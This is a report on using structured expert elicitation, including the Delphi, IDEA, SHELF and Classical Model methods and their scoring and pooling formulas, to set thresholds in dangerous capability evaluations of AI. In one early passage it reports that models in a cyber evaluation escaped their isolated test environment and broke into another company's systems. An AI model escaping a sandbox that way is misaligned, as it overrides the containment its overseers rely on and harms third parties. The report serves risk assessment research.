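# Structured expert elicitation in the design of dangerous capability evaluations

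## Why capability evaluations depend on expert judgment

Structured expert elicitation collects expert judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges, by a fixed and documented procedure. Nuclear engineers, food safety agencies and climate scientists have long used it where data are scarce. More recently, researchers have applied it to dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could help cause serious harm, for example through biology or cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of AI risk. The account below covers only published methods and describes scenarios by type of actor, target and outcome, without operational detail.

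### From a score to a harm

A dangerous capability evaluation usually produces a score, which is not enough to tell whether a model is dangerous. If a model answers 80 percent of a set of hard biology questions correctly, for example, anyone capable of an attack may already know the answers, or the answers may be useless without a laboratory that no attacker has. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. To judge the risk, someone has to write a threat scenario, which describes who might cause a harm, to whom and with what outcome. Someone also has to set a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards.

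*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes each actor as climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible. The rungs are resources such as money, expertise, materials, equipment and staff. A state programme starts with much more of its ladder built than a novice does. AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures, but it cannot supply enriched uranium or a trusting audience for propaganda. The same model may therefore leave a novice far below the gate but bring a well-equipped laboratory close to it.

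In cybersecurity, software can supply many more of the rungs. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS counts this as a case of models climbing much of the ladder by themselves.

In biology, CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as people with only the internet. A separate trial of 153 participants working in a laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, better written plans do not necessarily lead to better laboratory work, and an evaluator who measured only the plans would have missed this.

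CSIS wants evaluators to state the outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and which physical constraints remain. Someone must still judge how many rungs each actor has. In the CSIS chart, the author made that judgment alone, which is fine for an illustration, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a more reliable one.

### Where experts come in

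Experts contribute at three points: the choice of scenario, the link from test results to real-world risk, and the level that triggers safeguards.

There are far more possible scenarios than anyone could model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, existing lists of each yield 560 combinations. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, drops the implausible ones, favours those with a historical record, adds a few novel ones and asks cyber experts to check the selection. A specialist then reviews each finished scenario. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested.

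Linking a test result to risk takes more judgment still. Risk modellers usually break a harm into factors and multiply them. For a single route to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all the routes. Each quantity is a risk factor, and the rise in a person's chance of success that comes from using the AI system is known as uplift.

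No benchmark measures these factors directly. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts to suppose that attackers have a model, and that a particular test task is the hardest it can solve, and then to estimate the factor's value. They aim to repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which would give a rough curve relating test performance to the risk factor. Modellers without an expert panel have to choose the numbers themselves, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge doing. They call the cyber inputs in their model illustrative and want them replaced with elicited estimates, incident data and better tests. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number.

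Setting a threshold involves deciding how much harm society will tolerate, which is a question of value, and estimating which test result corresponds to a risk of that size, which is a question of fact. Legislators have begun to answer the first question. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The answer to the second question is very uncertain, but experts can help estimate it. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend that modellers separate facts from values as far as possible, and they treat elicitation as a tool for questions of fact.

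Developers' published thresholds make this hard. Jackson and colleagues object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe a real concern without providing a measure of it. Anterola and colleagues find that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

### Why data alone cannot settle it

Hanea and colleagues advise organisers to turn to experts only where other data are insufficient and the chances of getting more are limited. Catastrophic misuse of AI fits that description. The catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so these models can't be checked against past events the way an actuary checks a flood model against flood records. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But attackers in those years had weaker models or none, so the bound is a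 poor guide to the years ahead.

Data on cybercrime are poor, even though it has many victims. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI's complaint centre recorded for 2024 with a 2026 estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts, but the interval for the worldwide estimate alone spans a factor of ten. The usual records of software vulnerabilities also do not typically note whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to see, it will become harder to find out what they achieve without AI, which is the baseline any estimate of uplift needs.

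Last year's success rate may also be out of date, because defenders deploy new protections and attackers change tactics, sometimes within a single attack. Secrecy further limits the evidence. CSIS observes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems. Companies also often rely on proprietary tests that outsiders cannot check.

Experts can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing use of elicitation as partly a way of compensating for weak evaluations, and they add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Better evaluations would improve panels' answers by giving them more data.

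### What informal consultation hides

Hanea and colleagues report that informal methods of consulting experts, such as calling a few respected specialists and writing down what they say, still prevail. But people make predictable errors when they put numbers on uncertain things, and a casual conversation leaves no record of those errors.

One such error is anchoring, the tendency to judge later quantities by whatever number comes up first. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested it on about 180 people who attended his training courses. He asked them how probable it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales and, separately, more than 2 million. Half saw the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities on both questions than the other half. The participants were not a random sample, as he admits, but he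 randomized the question order and saw the same pattern in nearly all ten courses.

Overconfidence is the other well-known problem. When studies asked people for ranges with a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, as few as 65 percent of the ranges contained it. Meetings create further problems because junior members defer to senior ones and groups seeking agreement tend to become overconfident.

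Health economics shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect bias in expert estimates afterwards. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that appraises medical treatments. Expert opinion was used in 23 of them and informed 173 quantities, but only four appraisals gave specific detail on the method, such as a questionnaire or transcript. Without a record of how an estimate was produced, reviewers cannot check it for anchoring. In many fields, later events expose bad estimates. If catastrophic misuse never happens, as everyone hopes, reviewers have little except the elicitation procedure by which to judge an estimate.

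### The main procedures

AI researchers also use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability, for instance through better prompts or access to tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about this capability elicitation and involves no expert panel. The institute reports that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Capability elicitation also affects expert panels, because experts who see scores from a poorly prompted model will start from too low a figure.

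The Delphi method goes back to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits with the core principles of structured elicitation. Each expert answers alone. The organisers return an anonymous summary of the group's answers, each expert may revise, and the cycle repeats with no other contact between the experts. Classic versions aim at consensus, but Soares and colleagues found no settled definition of it, with studies accepting anything from 51 to 80 percent agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version does not aim at consensus. It fixes the number of rounds and combines the final answers mathematically. The method is now used for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts how likely different severities of harm were over five years under two scenarios.

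The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Experts study the questions and answer privately, see one another's answers under codenames, discuss them with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) gives an example about the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts estimated 0.50 or less, but the outlier raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.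 One example proves little, and most of the improvement seems to have come from one person's correction, but an unrecorded meeting might never have revealed that error.

IDEA's best-known feature is its four-part question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a level of confidence, usually between 50 and 100 percent, that the truth lies in the range. The bounds come first so that the expert thinks about extreme cases before settling on a best guess that could act as an anchor. Because experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales every range to a common one. With lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, best guess *B*, stated confidence *C* and common level *S*, the new bounds are

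lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

If an expert gives a range of 10 to 40, with a best guess of 20 and 60 percent confidence, the analyst widens the range to about 7 to 47 to bring it to the 80 percent level. Participants often ask why they must state a confidence level that the analyst then replaces. Hemming and colleagues answer that an earlier experiment found less overconfidence when people had to choose their own level. They drop the confidence question for the probability of a one-off event, since few people can say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues use the four-part form for every risk factor, including probabilities.

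Some methods seek agreement among the experts. The best known is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield. According to the university's *Approaching uncertainty*, the organisers first assemble the relevant evidence, and the experts make independent judgments and then see each other's. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would sum up the views in the room, and the group settles on one probability distribution. This lets experts argue properly, but it also exposes them to the pressures of a meeting. O'Hagan doubts whether a group that has compromised really holds the belief it agrees to.

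In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the organisers test the experts and give more weight to those who score better. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For example, one panel that projected future rates of antibiotic resistance also estimated ten past rates for which data existed. The organisers score each expert on statistical accuracy (how closely the share of true answers that fall inside the expert's ranges matches the probability the expert gave) and on informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). The experts need not talk to one another.

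IDEA can also use this weighting, so the methods overlap. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment comparing IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model. The case for any of them therefore rests on evidence about its separate steps, and scoring experts on seed questions is the step with the most data.

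## How expert judgments are scored and combined

In the Classical Model, experts answer every question, seed or real, by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the 50th percentile, the median. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the truth 90 percent of the time.

Percentiles are awkward for small counts and rates. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of ten healthy coral reefs. An expert who expects one of them to become diseased needs a 5th percentile below one, and the only lower count is zero. Taken literally, that answer means there is a one in 20 chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. Similarly, when a percentage is very small, experts tend to give 0 percent as the 5th percentile, and the analyst then has to adjust the figure slightly.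 Panels that estimate rare harms can expect to encounter this problem often.

### Statistical accuracy

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, 5 percent of true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45 percent in each of the two middle bins and 5 percent in the highest.

With *N* seed questions, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers that actually fall in the four bins, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst measures the mismatch by relative information, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

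*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

An empty bin adds nothing. *I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Even a perfect expert will show some mismatch by luck, so the analyst asks how much luck would produce. If true answers fell into the bins independently and with the expected probabilities, 2*N* × *I* would roughly follow a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a draw from that curve is at least as large as the observed value:

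statistical accuracy = Prob(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *I*)

Statisticians call this a p-value. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simpler version that counts only the misses. An expert whose 90 percent ranges are sound has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more answers out of ten, 1 percent for four or more and 0.2 percent for five or more. They use the p-value to grade experts and do not reject anyone for a low p-value.

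Take two experts who each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. Then

*I* = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0444

and 2*N* × *I* is 20 × 0.0444, or about 0.89. The score is 0.83, the highest anyone can get with ten questions, since half an answer cannot fall in a bin. For the second expert the true answers fall 4, 1, 1 and 4. Then

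*I* = 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 1.363

and 2*N* × *I* is about 27.25, which gives a score of about 0.000005. This expert was badly overconfident: eight of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have missed about one.

The formula also detects bias because it uses four bins. Suppose an expert's ranges contain all ten answers, but every answer lies above the expert's median. Counting misses would not reveal the bias, but the formula gives a score of about 0.001. The formula penalizes caution much less. If all ten answers fall inside the ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is 0.55, even if the ranges are too wide to be useful.

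Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that on four of them one expert's median was exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it. Hanea and Nane would treat both experts as well calibrated, and they suggest comparing scores with a threshold such as 0.05. They also show that the chi-squared curve is a rough approximation with ten questions. The weights still use the raw scores, so the expert who scored 0.83 would get about twice the weight of the other if they were equally informative.

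Experts can also be scored in other ways, and their standing depends partly on which measure the analyst chooses. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, tested the continuous ranked probability score and found that it penalizes statistical inaccuracy less, because it is insensitive to estimates that lean consistently to one side. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures on 6,864 expert estimates and found that they behave differently.

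### Informativeness

The second score rewards experts who concentrate their probability. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed question, the true answer, and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. An expert who knew nothing would spread probability evenly over this interval. The analyst spreads each real expert's probability evenly within each bin and measures how far the result departs from that flat line. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the interval's length that the four bins take up, then

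informativeness = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

averaged over the questions. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise measuring on a logarithmic scale.

For a percentage, with the interval set at 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores about 1.15. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite a range of 60 points, because that expert puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

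An expert's informativeness score depends on the other experts' answers, which help to set the interval, so scores cannot be compared between studies. The score also doesn't depend on whether the expert is right, so an expert can raise it at will by giving very narrow ranges.

### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores:

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy is at least *α*

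weight = 0, otherwise

and then divides each weight by the total so that they sum to one. Colson and Cooke report that informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy therefore decides most of the outcome. In the example above, the first expert would get about 80,000 times the weight of the second even if the second were twice as informative. Narrow ranges can't rescue an expert whose ranges are usually wrong.

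*Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical supplement to a paper by Cooke and two colleagues, justifies the cut-off *α* as a way to remove any incentive for experts to misstate their beliefs. With a cut-off, an expert can maximise the expected score over a long run of questions only by stating true beliefs. Ten questions are not a long run, however, and critics have objected that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always rewards honesty.

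Theory requires a cut-off for accuracy scores but doesn't set its level, so the analyst tries each expert's score in turn, from the lowest, which keeps everyone, to the highest, which keeps only the most accurate expert. Each cut-off produces a different combined distribution, which practitioners call a "decision maker" and treat as a virtual expert. Because this distribution has percentiles for the seed questions, the analyst can score it the same way as the experts and keep the version with the highest product of accuracy and informativeness.

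This usually leaves very few experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on invasive species in the Great Lakes, who answered 13 seed questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about 0.000000001, and only two received any weight.

Hanea and Nane admit that giving seven out of nine experts no weight makes analysts nervous, but they reply that an expert with zero weight still helps to set the interval for each question. In one study of ice sheets, the best combination used only two experts. Removing either of them hardly changed its accuracy, but removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. This is a reasonable argument for keeping such experts on the panel, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks their views on the real questions should count.

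The procedure does not always find the best combination. In a defence study, three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy score, but combining all three did worse than relying on any one of them. Dropping one particular expert solved the problem. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlated answers caused this, but that has not been confirmed.

Analysts can also vary an expert's weight from question to question, using the informativeness of each answer instead of the expert's average informativeness across questions. Experts who know little about a question can then reduce their influence on it by giving a wide range. This works only if they can tell which questions they know little about.

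### Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles

Once the analyst has the weights, the Classical Model combines experts by linear pooling. For any value *x*, each expert's distribution gives a probability *F*(*x*) that the truth is no higher than *x*, and the pool takes the weighted average of those probabilities:

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + … 

Equal weighting uses the same formula with every *w* the same, and needs no seed questions.

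Hanea and Nane illustrate pooling with three experts who estimate a percentage. The first answers 5, 15 and 25 and has a weight of 0.8, the second answers 40, 50 and 60 with a weight of 0.15, and the third answers 70, 85 and 90 with a weight of 0.05. The pooled median is about 18, close to the first expert's. But the pooled 90 percent range runs from about 5 to 79, because the other two experts have a combined weight of 0.2 and put nearly all of their probability above 40. This is useful in a risk assessment because a minority's warning stays visible in the upper tail.

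Many people would instead average the percentiles, taking the weighted mean of the three experts' lower figures, of their medians, and of their upper figures. For the same three experts, that gives a range of about 14 to 34, which excludes nearly all the values the second and third consider plausible.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give a starker example. One expert's 90 percent range is [0, 1] and another's is [10, 11]. Averaging the percentiles gives [5, 6], which overlaps neither range. If the analyst fills in the experts' distributions using the Classical Model's rule, each expert assigns less than a 0.5 percent probability to the true value lying between 5 and 6, but the averaged range assigns it 90 percent. An equally weighted pool of the two distributions preserves the disagreement, with a 90 percent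 range from just above 0 to just below 11 and most of the probability near the two ends.

The algebra explains why averaged percentiles come out so narrow. Let *F* and *G* be the two experts' distributions, with densities *f* and *g*, and let *H* be the distribution that results from averaging their percentiles, with density *h*. For every probability *r*,

*H*⁻¹(*r*) = ½ [*F*⁻¹(*r*) + *G*⁻¹(*r*)]

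Differentiating both sides with respect to *r* gives

1/*h* = ½ (1/*f* + 1/*g*)

where each density is taken at its own distribution's *r*-th percentile. So *h* is the harmonic mean of *f* and *g*. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, who reproduce this proof, show how different the two kinds of mean can be: the ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, while the harmonic mean is about 0.02.

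The choice of how to combine judgments matters even to someone who wants only a single best estimate. In 2017 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a panel of 48 experts on how illnesses spread through food and water. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, and the answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, presumably because some experts guessed very high. The medians of the pooled distributions, with equal weights and with performance weights, were both close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but barely move the median of a pooled distribution.

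Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern across 570 seed questions from 49 studies. The error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of their equally weighted pooled distributions, as a geometric mean across questions. Neither method weights experts by performance, so the improvement comes entirely from asking experts for distributions and pooling those.

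In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) defend averaging percentiles. They prove that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (pooling) but always a narrower distribution, and it did better in forecasts of growth and inflation from a survey of professional economists. But in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) applied it to 49 expert panels, and the combined answers fell below the 0.05 level of statistical accuracy in 28 of them, compared with two for equally weighted pools. The results may differ because economists forecasting next year's growth work from much the same data and differ modestly, so averaging percentiles hides little disagreement. Experts on an unprecedented harm can differ by orders of magnitude, so pooling is safer for them.

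*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes a third option, which is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. The median is better calibrated than the pool when experts are independent and individually well calibrated, but few panels meet both conditions.

### What makes a good seed question

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions assumes that people who do well on those questions will also do well on the real ones, so the seed questions need to test the same skill.

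Seed questions should not test general knowledge. Colson and Cooke (2018) give the population of Venice as an example of what to avoid, because experts do no better than other people on such questions and their scores do not predict how they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane add that a seed should have the same format as the real questions and, like them, make the expert weigh several uncertainties at once rather than recall a fact. Skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. In studies that tested experts on both single quantities and the relationship between two quantities, those who were better at one tended to be worse at the other.

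Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and timing. A seed question can cover the same subject as the real questions or an adjacent one. It is a prediction if the answer is still to come, or a retrodiction if the answer is already recorded but unknown to the experts.

The most desirable seed questions ask for predictions on the same subject as the panel's main questions. For example, a panel might meet in November 2019 to estimate what share of children in Europe will be unvaccinated in 2030, when the World Health Organization is due to publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 that December. The 2015 to 2018 figures make good seeds because the experts can't look them up and the organisers only have to wait a month for the answers.

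Hanea and Nane consider retrodictions on the same subject and predictions on an adjacent subject reasonably desirable, and call adjacent retrodictions a last resort. Confidential reports of past *Salmonella* outbreaks in Dutch provinces could supply same-subject retrodictions for a panel estimating cases in those provinces. If the panel's real question were about the whole European Union, Hanea and Nane would class the same reports as adjacent.

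The organisers have to keep the answers to the seed questions from the experts. In *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues (2021) report that the CDC team built its 14 seed questions from unpublished data. The experts could not consult any sources while answering these questions or go back to them afterwards, but they could read what they liked for the real questions. Specialists who help to write the seed questions cannot sit on the panel, which is a real drawback in a small field.

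Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 real questions. Finding seed questions takes deep knowledge of the subject. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the team spent more time agreeing on them than writing them.

### Why unprecedented harms have few seeds

If a harm has never happened, there are no records for a retrodiction, and organisers can't count on it happening within a few months to test a prediction. Seed questions therefore have to come from adjacent subjects. Where related data exist, they may be secret, or so well known that the experts remember them.

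Adjacent seeds can be close to the real question. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on an oyster parasite that had reached a new host species. There were no data on the parasite in that host, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the new host. Biologists have good reasons to think such cases are comparable. It is much less clear what would count as comparable to an AI-assisted attack. Hanea and Nane also say that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects.

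The Classical Model is also hard to apply to many risk factors in models of AI misuse, because they are probabilities that some stage of an attack succeeds. The Classical Model works for continuous quantities such as rates and amounts. A version for the probabilities of events exists, but it needs many more seeds, and practitioners have rarely used it. An organiser can rephrase such a probability as the share of attempts that would succeed, but can then score the experts only if someone has counted real attempts of a similar kind.

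Another reason to doubt expert predictions of misuse is that misuse depends on what attackers and defenders decide to do. Colson and Cooke think expert judgment works best for things that one could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in people. They warn that expertise in predicting an outcome may not exist when the outcome depends heavily on people's decisions.

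Panels on political violence and terrorism have still used the Classical Model, with seeds drawn from records of more common events. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines one such panel, which used 21 seeds about terrorist attacks, insurgencies and conflicts in different regions and periods. Eight of the seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in 2016 in eight regions. If violence rose unexpectedly worldwide that year, an expert could miss on all eight for that one reason, but the formula would count eight separate mistakes. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, with a range of 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions.

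Cooke's appendix defends the assumption that an expert's errors are independent across questions. It argues that users of a study want this independence, because experts whose errors follow a pattern still have something to learn. Calleo replies that even an ideal expert, with exactly the right range for every question, will make correlated errors when the questions share a cause. In simulations, up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts fell below 0.05 on the standard score, when only 5 percent should have. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited benefit, because if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

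Correcting for this still left the political violence panel with low scores. All 15 experts who answered every seed question had scored below 0.001, and after the correction only one came near 0.05. The corrected weights also did not improve forecasts in Calleo's simulations. The correction mainly changes how much an outsider should infer from a low score.

Colson and Cooke point out that reviewers who do not accept the seed questions as a fair test will not accept weights based on them either. A team without credible seed questions can still weight its experts' judgments equally, but it has no evidence of how often their 90 percent ranges contain the true value.

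## Does weighting experts by past performance help?

Performance weighting is worth the cost of the seed questions only if the weighted answers are better than those from an equally weighted pool.

The ideal test would be to compare each combination with the true answers to a panel's real questions once they are known. Organisers can rarely do this, so nearly all the evidence comes from the seed questions.

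In 2008 Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens published the results of 45 Classical Model studies, known as the TU Delft database. These early studies had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions. Later analyses mostly use studies from after 2006, which were better funded and better documented. In 2017 Colson and Cooke analysed 33 of these later studies, whose clients included the European Commission, the British government and the US Department of Homeland Security. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

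### How much experts differ

About three quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05 on the Classical Model's accuracy test, too low for their ranges to be called statistically accurate. Across the 33 earlier studies, the best expert's score within a panel averaged 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean). In seven of those panels, even the best expert scored below 0.05.

A pool can be accurate even when its members are not, so low individual scores are not a strong case against equal weighting. To find out whether weights help, one has to compare the pooled distributions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists results for 58 studies. One appears to be the political violence panel that Calleo re-examined, where every expert who answered all the seed questions scored below 0.001. The panel's pooled distribution scored 0.44 with equal weights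 and 0.13 with performance weights. The performance-weighted distribution was more informative, but not by enough to make up for its lower score. Pooling people who disagree produces wide ranges, which helps when each of them is overconfident.

### Scoring the combinations

The easiest way to compare the two combinations is to score them on the same seed questions that produced the weights. On this in-sample test, performance weighting had the higher combined score (accuracy times informativeness) in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and in 53 of the 58 on Cooke's longer list. The test is biased towards performance weighting, because the analyst has usually picked the cut-off that maximises this same score on the same questions.

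Performance weighting can also win when neither combination is accurate enough to rely on. In a five-expert panel listed as "Spain", it counts as the winner because its combined score was about nine times higher, but both combinations had accuracy scores below 0.0001.

A fairer test is cross-validation, which holds some questions back for scoring. Suppose a study has ten seed questions. The analyst picks eight, calculates the experts' weights from those, and scores both combinations on the other two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways to pick eight questions from ten, then averages the scores. If the ratio of the performance-weighting average to the equal-weighting average is above 1, performance weighting did better.

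Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be 0.001. In the larger set, performance weighting did better in 42 of 49 studies, and the corresponding chance is about 2 in 10 million.

Using 80 percent of the questions for training is a compromise. Weights based on only a few questions depend heavily on luck and vary widely from one training set to the next, but using more questions for training leaves fewer for testing. Colson and Cooke found that this variation mostly disappears once the training set reaches 70 percent of the questions, and that at 80 percent the weights resemble those the real study would use. But when that leaves only two questions for testing, the test is crude because the accuracy score can take only five different values.

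The weights can also remain unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 training sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them had no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate the particular combination a study uses.

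How strong the result looks depends on how the questions are split between training and testing. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) had recommended nearly the opposite split, using less than half of the questions for training and at least eight for testing. With ten questions, that means training on one or two. When Colson and Cooke trained on 10 percent of the questions, performance weighting won 22 of the 33 studies. On 20 percent it won 19, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all training sizes, it won 23, with a probability of 0.018 if the methods were equal. Performance weighting was ahead on average at every size, so the direction of the result seems solid, but the very small probabilities depend more on the choice of split.

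Older studies gave similar results. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues ran every possible split on 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Colson and Cooke removed the studies that overlapped with their own and those that Eggstaff had divided to save computing time, then added the rest to their 33. Performance weighting did better in 54 of the resulting 73.

### Narrower ranges, lower accuracy

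Performance weighting won these tests because it was more informative, even though it was less accurate. In the 49 studies, its average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In the 33 earlier studies, it had about 75 percent of the accuracy of equal weighting and about twice the informativeness. Multiplying these gives 1.5, close to the overall ratio of 1.44. Doubling the informativeness score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 percent range.

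Neither 0.43 nor 0.54 is a bad score, since an ideal expert would average about 0.5. But short tests are poor at detecting overconfidence. Cooke calculated that on five seed questions, an ideal expert averages 0.50, while one whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 80 percent of the time averages 0.41. By his account, the scores of the two kinds of combination typically lie within about that range, so the weighted combination may well be mildly overconfident. With five questions per study, it would take about 75 studies to tell an ideal expert from a mildly overconfident one.

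Whether narrower ranges are worth some loss of accuracy depends on the decision. In the combined score, doubling informativeness makes up for halving accuracy. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate and has a safety margin. A regulator who mainly worries that the true harm lies above the top of the range could reasonably reject it and use equal weights.

The gains also come disproportionately from panels with one excellent expert. The ratio of held-out scores averaged 1.63 across the 49 studies, 2.0 in those where performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 in the rest. The best expert's accuracy mattered even more. The ratio was 2.1 where that expert scored above 0.5 and 1.2 where the score was lower. The number of experts, the number of seed questions, and the choice between interviews and group sessions had less effect.

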